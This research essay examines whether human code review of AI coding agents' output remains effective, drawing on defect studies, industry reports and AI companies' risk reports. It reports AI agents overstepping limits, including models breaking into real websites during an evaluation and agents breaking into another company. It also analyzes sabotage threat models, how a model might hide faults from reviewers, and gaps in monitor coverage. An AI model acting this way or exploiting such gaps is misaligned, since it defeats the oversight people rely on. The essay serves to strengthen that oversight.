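Neither warnings nor complexity directly measures faults. Many warnings are false alarms, and the billing function that ignores refunds would probably trigger none. Complexity matters for oversight mainly because it makes code harder to review. A rise in complexity this year could lower the share of faults that reviewers catch next year, even if they try just as hard.

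Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so many had hardly anyone to review code. Output rose only briefly, and people judge their own speed badly. A developer who formed an impression of her speed in the first month could easily keep it after the gain had gone, although nobody asked these developers how fast they felt.

### Experienced maintainers with more to review

Larger projects usually have a few experienced people who keep bad code out, and AI can leave them less time for their own programming. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the period after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021.

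The preview officially supported five programming languages. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others over the year before the release and the year after. They chose projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, because its staff probably had early access.

Projects in the supported languages gained 18% more lines of code and 4% more pull requests. The least active quarter of contributors made 44% more commits. The most active quarter made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, about ten more per person each year.

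Rework also rose, by 2.4% for the same number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues defined rework as any commit that a contributor added to a pull request after submitting it. They interpret the increase as a sign of lower quality, but it could also mean that reviewers had become more demanding. Contributors made these corrections before the merge, so the measure mostly reflects problems that somebody caught. A project whose reviewers had stopped paying attention would have very little rework.

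In 2021, Copilot suggested a few lines at a time, and the researchers couldn't see who was using it. The study is better evidence about who does the extra work than about how good agents' code is today. It does show how output can grow while the people best able to judge it have less time to write their own code.

### Fixes after the merge

Two studies from 2026 come closer to counting escaped defects, because they measure how often accepted code later needed fixing.

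*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line that people and AI agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Bug fixes changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human-written lines within 180 days of the merge. Among similar files within the same project, the rate for agents' lines was about 1.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.16). An automatic security scanner also flagged severe problems about 1.5 times as often per line in agents' code as in human-written code.

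Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted whole changes instead of lines. They looked for a later pull request that repaired each change, and verified the matches with an AI model checked against human judgments. A fix followed within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' merged changes and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

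Suppose a team used to merge 100 human-written changes a month and now merges 300 from agents. At the rates in this study, the number of changes needing a fix would rise from about 2.3 a month to 11. Even if agents' changes needed fixes no more often than people's, tripling the output would have raised the number to about 7, so more of the increase comes from the extra output than from the higher rate of fixes. Xia and Miller found signs of such an increase. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher.

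A later fix suggests that a fault got past review, but not that it affected any users. The number of fixes also depends on how hard people look for faults and how easy they are to repair. In about 70% of the cases that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, the agent that wrote the faulty change also submitted the fix. Agents' changes may therefore get more fixes partly because asking an agent for one takes little effort. Faults that nobody has noticed are missing from both studies.

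### Evidence that quality has held up

Other measures of what happens to code after the merge are more favorable to AI. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon people or agents changed or deleted AI-written and human-written code when all kinds of modification were counted together.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines from 215 projects and analyzed them in many ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human-written code. Code from Devin, an agent that works more autonomously, often seemed to need changing sooner than human-written code when the researchers treated every line as independent. That difference mostly disappeared once they accounted for how lines in the same project tend to change together.

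They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and again found no significant overall difference, but whether agents' code received more corrective work depended on how they classified the commits. In their earlier work, a classification error made agents' code appear to receive far more preventive maintenance than human-written code, because a keyword search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to commit messages. The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

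Long survival doesn't prove that code is good either, because developers may avoid changing code they don't understand. But if agents' code were so bad that people soon had to throw it away, these studies should have found that.

Newer models have probably narrowed any remaining gap between AI and human code. Most of the agent-written code in these studies dates from 2025, and Anthropic says that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it in 2026. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible given how much the models have improved.

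Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024. If the number of faults per line has stayed the same and reviewers used to miss 30% of them, reviewers, both human and automated, could now miss no more than about 4% without letting more defects through than before. If newer models make fewer mistakes than people, reviewers could miss a larger share, but faults per line would have to fall by seven eighths before a 30% miss rate was acceptable again.

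### What the industry figures count

Companies that sell software tools have data on far more teams than most academic studies cover, but their figures usually can't show which code AI wrote. One of the most widely available datasets comes from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code when developers submit it. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million of these runs, called workflows, from September 2025.

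The average number of daily runs was 59% higher than a year earlier, mostly because of the busiest teams. The median team's daily runs rose by only 4%. Its runs rose 15% on feature branches, where developers work on a change before merging it, but fell 7% on the main branch, which holds the shared code. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in over five years.

CircleCI concludes that most teams are writing more code and shipping less. But the amount of code in a run varies, so a team that merges fewer, longer changes will have fewer runs on its main branch even if it ships just as much. A failed run can mean that the tests caught a defect, not that one escaped, and runs also fail when a test is unreliable or set up wrongly. The pattern is consistent with worse code getting past reviewers and failing the tests, but CircleCI didn't measure review.

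It also sells "autonomous validation" as a remedy for the bottleneck it describes. Bowley's *More code, less delivery* questions its claim that fewer than one team in 20 has turned AI into faster delivery. Workflows in the supposedly successful group average six seconds, which is hardly enough time to test anything substantial.

The decline may also have been temporary. According to CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), the success rate on the main branch recovered to 76.7%, and the median team's activity there was no longer falling. The success rate was still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024, but it would probably have kept falling if more AI-written code simply meant more failures.

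DORA, a research program at Google, asks about failures after release, which are closer to escaped defects. Its measures of instability include the share of releases that fail and need immediate repair, and the share that are unplanned fixes. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI adoption to higher output, a reversal of the previous year's finding, but also to more instability. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the instability. However, the numbers come from a survey of nearly 5,000 professionals (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025), so they depend on what people remember and believe about their teams.

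A later DORA report on the financial return from AI seems more alarming. According to a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, the report found that incidents rose by 242% per pull request and by nearly 60% per month. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half, but other studies find an increase. The figures probably come from different samples or different kinds of average, and the 242% figure is a poor guide to how much less reliable software has become.

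The same report's financial model assumes a much smaller change, from 5% of releases failing to 6%. A team that went from 100 releases to 150 would then have nine failures instead of five.

GitClear, which sells code-analysis software, has reported increases in duplicated code and in churn, meaning lines that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding them, typically within two weeks. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that these reports compare code from before and after Copilot became available, not projects that use AI with projects that don't. Other changes in software development over those years could therefore have contributed to the increases.

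Studies with better comparison groups only partly support these claims. Duplication didn't rise significantly in either of the first two difference-in-differences studies, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found increases of about 15% when they split the agent-first projects into two groups. Rahman and colleagues measured churn and report that within two weeks of the merge, developers or agents had changed 8.3% of the lines written by supervised agents, 9.6% of those written by humans and 12.0% of those written by Devin.

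### Telling worse code from weaker review

If a careful study found that escaped defects had risen from 3 to 4.5 per 100 changes, the agent might be writing worse code, or reviewers might be catching a smaller share of defects. Either could produce the same rise, as in the invented numbers below.

| Per 100 changes | Faulty when submitted | Share caught | Corrected before the merge | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
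| Before | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Worse code, same review | 15 | 70% | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Same code, weaker review | 10 | 55% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Bug fixes and incidents alone can't distinguish between these cases, because they depend only on the last column. But corrections before the merge go up if the code is worse and down if review is weaker. Counting corrections both before and after the merge for the same changes would therefore give researchers a useful clue, provided the early corrections fixed real faults rather than style.

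By this test, the extra rework after Copilot's release suggests worse code, or at least not weaker review. The falling share of requests for changes in *Habituation at the Gate* instead suggests weaker review or better code. But the two studies cover different tools, years and projects, and neither tracked the faults that remained after the merge.

Xia and Miller compared projects by how often they skipped review. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was ten percentage points higher, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human-written code. This would be expected if review catches faults particular to agents. However, the maintenance measure includes every kind of modification, not only bug fixes, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics the researchers examined explained only 6%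 of the variation between projects.

A more direct method would take a random sample of changes as the agent first submitted them. Experts who didn't know what happened next would look for faults, then check which ones remained after the merge. The number of faults they first found would measure the quality of the agent's code, and the number gone by the merge would show how much review had caught. None of the studies above did this. Open-source records often lack the agent's first version, because a developer may have corrected it before opening the pull request. A company that keeps its agents' logs would have that version, along with the reviewers' corrections and the later fixes, but it would have to pay experts to examine several hundred changes.

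## What safety cases assume about human review

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a coding agent won't get a serious fault into the code that trains a company's next model. An argument breaks this claim into simpler ones, and evidence supports each of those. Bodkin and colleagues mention two standard formats, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation. In both, the author has to show which evidence supports which claim.

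Suppose the company argues that a person reviews every change and that reviewers catch most serious faults. Logs showing an approval for every change may prove the first claim. The only evidence for the second may be its engineers' impression that they would notice a serious fault. That impression is weak evidence, because most participants in the coding-agent experiment who missed a silent defect were confident that the code was right.

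### Where Anthropic's February 2026 report relies on people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of February 2026, contains an unusually detailed public argument of this kind. Much of it concerns sabotage, in which a model with access to a company's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible."

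The argument rests on four general claims about the model: Anthropic had little reason to expect dangerous goals from the way it trained the model, its tests found none, the model probably couldn't have cheated on those tests, and the model was poor at reasoning secretly or carrying out long plans. Anthropic then examined eight ways in which sabotage could lead to disaster. For each, it listed the factors that lower the risk and rated their strength, as METR (2026) explains in a review of a nearly identical sabotage report.

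People appear mainly among the safeguards. One safeguard is "mandatory manual review and automatic (but non-blocking) Claude-based review of code" before it enters the shared codebase. "Non-blocking" means the AI reviewer could comment on a change but not stop it, so only the human reviewer could reject it. Manual review covered most of the important code for building models and running infrastructure, but only some research code.

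Anthropic also counted on its staff to report strange behavior. Staff typically used a new model for several days or weeks before it became the default, and they were especially inclined to report problems in the first few days. They also checked samples of training data by hand, and a second employee had to approve requests for access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

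The table shows what people were supposed to do about five of the eight dangers, and how Anthropic rated its monitoring or data checks against each.

| Danger | What people were supposed to do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model often does safety research badly on purpose | Notice odd reasoning or results as they work with it | Weak |
| The model sabotages a few important safety experiments | Watch its actions as they use it | Moderate |
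| The model hides security holes in code | Review the code before merging it | Moderate |
| The model corrupts the training data of later models | Check samples of the data | Moderate |
| The model runs an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company | Notice suspicious actions or unexplained use of computing power | Weak |

These ratings cover human and automated checks together, so they don't show how much Anthropic relied on human review alone. Anthropic didn't rate monitoring as strong against any of the eight dangers, and for each one it rated the model's apparent lack of any wish to commit sabotage at least as highly. The argument therefore relied more on Anthropic's beliefs about the model than on monitoring to catch sabotage.

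Still, Anthropic called its safeguards "load-bearing" for most of the dangers, meaning the conclusion could fail without those safeguards. It considered disaster "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work "with very little human oversight", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. It also said the report might no longer apply if AI did almost all of some critical safety or security work and human experts did not regularly check that work in enough depth to "spot serious issues sufficiently often."

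This standard is sensible because it concerns whether reviewers find problems, not merely whether they approve changes. But Anthropic didn't say how deep reviews must be or how often reviewers must spot serious issues. Without a number and a way to measure it, a company could fall below the standard and not notice. This gap is more likely to matter because Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August.

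### How later reports use human review

Anthropic's next risk report, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, lists "AI-assisted PR [pull request] reviews" among its "blocking interventions". In February, the automatic reviewer could not block a change. Giving AI a larger part in reviews may well have improved them, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the human reviewer contributes.

By August 2026, Anthropic had rebuilt the argument around eight claims, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*. One is that models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Another is that if a model turned out to behave badly in certain situations, Anthropic would probably stop it before it caused a catastrophe, because the model would have to think about its plan so much that somebody or something would catch it at least once. Anthropic also raised its overall risk rating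 from "very low" to "low".

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, prompted by an incident at OpenAI. The failure was in checking evaluation records, not in code review, but it shows that a lack of reports proves little. In February, Anthropic had cited such a lack, saying that neither its staff nor its monitors had found any seriously dangerous actions.

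OpenAI uses people mainly to judge what its monitors flag. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. OpenAI calls this an early pillar of a safety case, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed when some staff began using it. OpenAI paused access until it had added better monitoring, so close attention to real use worked as a safeguard. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when the new monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model may continue. However, the user also wants the task finished, and will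 probably become less careful if most of the pauses are false alarms.

### A survey of 16 employees

Developers use surveys to estimate how far AI has automated research, so a safety case can include respondents' misjudgments of how much AI speeds them up. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of AI speeding up research so much that society can't keep up, because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all the work of Anthropic's researchers.

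Anthropic's tests could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule this out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether it was more than 50% likely that better tools would let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none said it was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic based its judgment of the risk primarily on this survey.

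METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of it.

The sample was small enough to miss a substantial minority. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have about one chance in five of missing them all. A larger survey would fix this, but it wouldn't help if most employees were making the same mistake.

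If the employees misjudged the AI, the evidence on perceived speedup suggests that they probably overrated it. Overrating it should have made them more likely to answer yes, so their unanimous no is somewhat more reassuring than it would be if people tended to underrate AI. This doesn't make the survey reliable, because believing that AI saves time is different from believing that it could replace a colleague, and people might overrate AI on one and underrate it on the other.

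METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion, but not the use of such a survey to reach it.

Even an accurate survey has to be converted into an estimate of how much faster AI is progressing. After employees reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, putting the necessary speedup at about fivefold. It also mentions another group's model, which implies about eightfold.

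A fourfold gain was far too small to double progress by Anthropic's conversion, but nearly enough by Redwood's. METR later found that progress had roughly doubled at a time when Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speedup of about twelve times, which suggests that the fortyfold gain Anthropic's conversion required was much too high.

A company that knows its staff overestimate their speedups may also discount their reports too much. The overestimates in METR's 2025 trial are a good reason to distrust a reported fourfold gain, but they don't show that the true gain is harmless. If the gain is real, there is more work to review and less time before the next model, so dismissing it could lead the company to invest too little in oversight.

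### Confidence in place of a catch rate

Reviewers who misjudge how fast they are working can also affect a safety case. They may feel in control because their work is going smoothly, and their managers may then treat that confidence as evidence that review works.

Anthropic uses a Claude model to automatically monitor what coding agents do and flag suspicious actions. In tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks and at least 98% of those in two smaller sets from outside researchers. Anthropic gives no detection rate for the people who review pull requests, and says it put "only modest effort" into finding out how reliably employees report bad behavior.

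Claude Code usually had to ask the user before running a command that the user had not approved in advance. Anthropic found that this check appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because such reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, "leading to a low level of user caution."

Decades of research on automation would predict this. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. It didn't rely heavily on these approvals, but people reviewing pull requests also seldom find anything malicious, so we should expect them to lose some caution too unless a test shows otherwise.

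*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful concept for thinking about the missing evidence, the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers and good tools can still have a large gap if it doesn't use them.

AI can narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes, keeping detailed logs and freeing people's time for review. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving people with less first-hand knowledge of the code. A company's speedup therefore doesn't show whether its oversight has improved or declined.

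Staff surveys are one of the easiest measures to carry out among those Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. Of the measures they suggest for tracking oversight, the one that takes the most effort is a retrospective, in which a company studies its defects and how much review each one received. This difference in effort may help explain why risk reports contain opinions more often than catch rates.

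### How much a wrong assumption matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety case assumes human reviewers catch 80% of serious faults, but reviewers actually catch 40%. Of 100 such faults, 60 get through instead of 20, three times as many as the case allows for.

Adding another check should help, but how much depends on whether the two checks miss the same faults:

share that escapes both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

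If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults (20% × 20%) escape both. If the second check misses everything the first one missed, 20% escape, five times as many. Real checks will usually fall in between. For example, if the second check misses 60% of what got past the first, 12% escape.

| Human review catches | Automated check catches | Escapes per 100 faults if misses are unrelated | Escapes per 100 faults if misses overlap as much as possible |
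|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No automated check | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | No automated check | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 40% | 80% | 12 | 20 |
| 0% | 80% | 20 | 20 |

In the fourth row, the reviewer catches 40% of faults. If the automated check catches all of those faults too, as in the last column, the company could stop human review without letting any more faults through. Measuring each check separately can't reveal this overlap, so somebody has to test both on the same faults and count those that neither catches.

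We have good reasons to expect human reviewers and automated checks to miss some of the same faults. Subtle faults are hard for both to find. A reviewer who has seen the automated check pass may also look less carefully, much as students working in pairs in a flight simulator missed about as many events as students working alone. And if an AI model writes, describes and reviews a change, the human reviewer may start with the model's mistaken idea of what the code does.

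### Developers who say they no longer read the code

Some people at the leading AI companies have said publicly that they or their colleagues no longer read most of the code, and Bodkin and colleagues collect several of these statements. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code, wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and that they increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world."

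An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. Roon said this was recent and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the stages by which companies adopt AI and put Anthropic at the third stage and "pushing toward 4." As Bodkin and colleagues summarize it, people at the third stage step in only when something unusual happens, and the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on the agents' inputs. At the fourth stage, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception."

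Sundar Pichai said that engineers at Google approve the code AI writes there. That may be true, but we can't tell from it how much of the code they read.

Cherny's description, from July 2026, seems to conflict with the mandatory manual review in Anthropic's February report. The company may have changed its practice between February and July. Both accounts could also be accurate if a person must still approve each change to the shared code but relies mostly on the automatic review. In that case, reviewers check less before approving a change, even though the rule is the same.

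These few statements can't show how common the practice is. Selsam was arguing that AI is dangerous, and Cherny was describing a way of working with a product he created, so each had some reason to emphasize how much has changed. Research code may also need less reading than code that runs a product. But the statements come from people well placed to know, at companies whose safety depends partly on review. Anyone making a safety case that relies on close reading should explain why these statements don't apply to the code in question.

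### What EU law asks about over-reliance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, ignore or override its output, and stop it. Companies must also enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

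Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. In Skitka's experiments, explaining such errors to people made them follow wrong instructions less often but did not help them notice events the machine had missed. A company could probably meet the requirement by training its overseers, without testing whether they catch mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much overseers have to understand.

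For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by face recognition, Article 14 also requires in most cases that at least two people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This resembles two independent checks, though two people looking at the same misleading match may make the same mistake.

None of this applies yet. The European Commission proposed delaying several duties, including human oversight, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, and the delay is now law. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, they will apply from August 2, 2028 (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS,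 Slovenia's communications regulator).

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most of the review discussed here, because a coding agent that writes training code inside an AI company doesn't normally fall into a high-risk category. The developers of the most powerful models will therefore still largely decide what counts as adequate review of their own code.

### Can other safeguards make up for weak review?

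Developers can reply that a good safety case never depended on people reading every line of code. Anthropic says none of its safeguards gives very strong assurance alone, but that together they made it reasonably confident it would detect a model like Opus 4.6 if the model attempted sabotage many times. A company can run automated checks on far more code than people could read, and have its experts review the few changes that matter most. The Swedish mammography trial shows that people can check much less without apparent harm if they concentrate on the right cases.

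Anthropic also argues that it doesn't need to catch most attempts at misbehavior, because if it caught even a few, it would investigate, look for others and perhaps withdraw the model. This argument is strong when a model has to misbehave many times. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of ten is over 99%. An 80% chance per attempt would raise that only slightly, so the exact catch rate hardly matters.

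The share of attempts that review catches matters much more if a model needs only a few attempts. The chance that two attempts both go unnoticed is 4% if review catches 80% of them, but 36% if it catches 40%. Anthropic put sabotage of important safety experiments and hidden security holes in this low-frequency group. It expected such sabotage to be too difficult for Opus 4.6, but a more capable model might manage it.

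The automated safeguards also have gaps. The monitor that did well in tests examined at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each time it examines one, it reads everything the agent has done so far in the session, so it covers more than 10% of actions. But a single bad action at the end of a session could have as little as a 10% chance of being examined. At that rate, and with a 91% chance of recognizing the action if it examines it, the monitor would flag it about 9% of the time.

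After a monitor raises a flag, someone must recognize that it is important. Anthropic's monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. A Claude model discarded common false alarms, another summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic hadn't tested the filtering model or the whole process from beginning to end. The monitor makes human reading less important at the start, but it still depends on human judgment and other Claude models at the end.

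The reply is good if the company has checked that the other safeguards are enough. A simple check is to assume that human code review catches nothing and see whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, a decline in review doesn't threaten the case, and the company can leave review out of it. Otherwise, the company needs to measure how much its reviewers catch.

### Accidental faults and deliberate concealment

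Most of the evidence on human review concerns accidental faults, or planted ones that look accidental, while risk reports mainly cover models that cause harm on purpose. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations." Mowshowitz reports that by August, its account of misalignment explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. He objects that before OpenAI's agents broke into another company, most of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental harm, not part of a plan.

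Leaving out honest mistakes makes the argument easier to analyze, but it excludes the faults that weaker review is most clearly known to miss. Suppose an agent makes an ordinary error in the code that scores a safety test, so that a dangerous model passes. Because the agent meant no harm, Anthropic's alignment tests would find no bad intentions and a monitor would find no harmful plan in its reasoning. A reviewer who understood the code might be the only person likely to catch the error.

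The argument that catching a few attempts is enough doesn't work for accidental errors either. An obvious act of sabotage would alarm the whole company, but a reviewer who finds an accidental error usually just fixes it, and the other errors remain.

Results on accidental faults also don't measure how well people would catch a model that was trying to hide something. Such a model could place a fault where reviewers rarely look, split it across several harmless-looking changes, or give engineers a convincing innocent explanation for suspicious code. Anthropic itself mentions this last possibility. People who catch 40% of accidental faults might therefore catch a much smaller share of deliberate ones.

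Sabotage might be easier to catch than ordinary errors in some ways. A model may reveal a plan to sabotage in its written reasoning, but it would not reveal an ordinary error that way. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 struggled with some kinds of subtlety, and a clumsy attempt at sabotage could be more conspicuous than an honest mistake. But these are mostly reasons to expect automated monitors to work, and they will weaken as models become more capable.

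We have very little direct evidence about how human reviewers handle deliberate concealment. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, people had altered the AI tools, and no model was choosing how to avoid its reviewers. Anthropic's finding that simple disguises could get a command past its users is closer to what a safety case has to address. But it concerns quick approvals, not full code review, so it doesn't give a catch rate that a safety case could use.

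## Ways to restore review or replace it

A company can test its reviewers by planting faults in the work they review and counting how many they catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using a system that many countries require. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Screeners learn afterwards which threats were fake. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

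### Planting faults in code

To do the same for code review, a company would add a fault to some of its agents' changes before a colleague reviews them, then remove it before the merge. The share of these faults that reviewers catch is a direct measure of effective oversight. Approval counts are not, because reviewers approve faulty changes when they miss the fault, as well as sound ones. Confidence ratings are little better, since participants in the coding-agent experiment were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

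Planted faults also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones got through:

real faults missed ≈ real faults caught × (share of planted faults missed ÷ share of planted faults caught)

Suppose two teams each review 300 changes and catch nine real faults, so their approval records look identical. One team also catches 30 of 40 planted faults, so it has probably missed about three real ones. The other catches only 12 of the 40, which suggests it has missed about 21. A reviewer who rightly checks a reliable agent's work less closely will also miss more planted faults, so a falling catch rate doesn't prove carelessness. The estimate of missed real faults shows whether the lighter checking is doing harm.

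A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch faults. If they catch 28 of 40 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 50%, a company would need about 90 planted faults before the fall and 90 after it.

The faults also have to look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the airport images, 34% of the images seemed to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The airport's screeners found 88% of the fictional threats, but some of them may have noticed that the images looked fake. A fault that doesn't resemble an agent's usual mistakes could inflate a code reviewer's score in the same way.

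*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make the faults more realistic. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. They based the problems on a catalog of what reviewers find in practice and avoided anything as obvious as a crash. Professional developers who reviewed the programs without AI found a median of 50% of the problems.

Planting faults might also make people better at finding them. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This could become a bigger problem in code review as agents make fewer mistakes. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on a series of screens, only 10% of which had a T. When the researchers added 50 screens that were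 much more likely to have a T, and revealed the answers afterwards, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a screen had no T.

Later experiments suggested that the extra screens helped by making Ts seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets similar to the planted ones. If the same is true of code, planting faults like missing refunds might not help reviewers notice security holes. A company that planted faults for a month and then stopped also couldn't assume its reviewers would keep catching as many.

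This should slow work only slightly, because reviewers would have to read most of these changes anyway. But someone has to write convincing faults and make sure none reaches users.

### Tracing the real defects

Chan and colleagues propose learning from real defects as well. For a random sample of pull requests, data analyses and training logs, a company would record what kind of human review each one had and how much AI helped with it. It would also record how severe each defect was and whether it was found during review, after review or in use. Recording who or what found each defect would let the company see how much its reviewers contribute beyond the automated checks.

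Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often produce work together and experts can disagree about what counts as a defect. The records would also omit undiscovered defects. If a company reviews its riskiest changes most closely, those changes may still have the most defects, which would make close review look useless. Planted faults avoid the last two problems, but they cover only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

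Neither method shows how reviewers would cope with a model that hides what it is doing. To test this, Chan and colleagues suggest telling an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of the company's working environment, then measuring how often the company's safeguards catch it. Companies could include human reviewers in this test. It would be less realistic than planting faults in everyday work, but it addresses the kind of fault for which there is the least evidence.

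### Changing how reviewers work

Which changes are worth making depends on why people check less. Rotating reviewers won't help much if they simply have too much to read.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate reviewers | Habituation | Only proposed | New reviewers need time to learn the project |
| Re-examine long runs of approvals | Habituation | Only proposed | Second reviews, many of them unnecessary |
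| Limit the number of changes | Dilution | Only proposed | Fewer merges |
| Make each change smaller | Dilution | Indirect: reviewers miss more in large changes | Time spent splitting up the work |
| Match review depth to risk | Dilution | Worked in mammography, only proposed for code | None, if it saves more reading than it adds |
| Reminders and forced delays | Lapses of attention | Mostly failed in experiments outside software | A short wait |

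Yu and colleagues suggest the first two changes, along with a dashboard that shows reviewers how their approval rate is changing and how many defects later turned up. If people approve more because they have learned how to get good code from the agent, rotation would remove the people who know the agent best. Long runs of approvals are a weak warning sign. If 95% of an agent's changes are sound, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. The dashboard would probably have few defects to show, because reviewers seldom hear about their misses, but a company could add the results for planted faults.

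Limiting the volume of changes is the most direct way to keep review from being diluted, but it also requires the greatest sacrifice of time or output. If a team's output tripled from 100 changes a week to 300, the team would need another 100 hours a week to keep spending half an hour reviewing each change. Otherwise, it would have to give up the extra output. Companies that adopted agents for speed are unlikely to choose such a limit for all their code.

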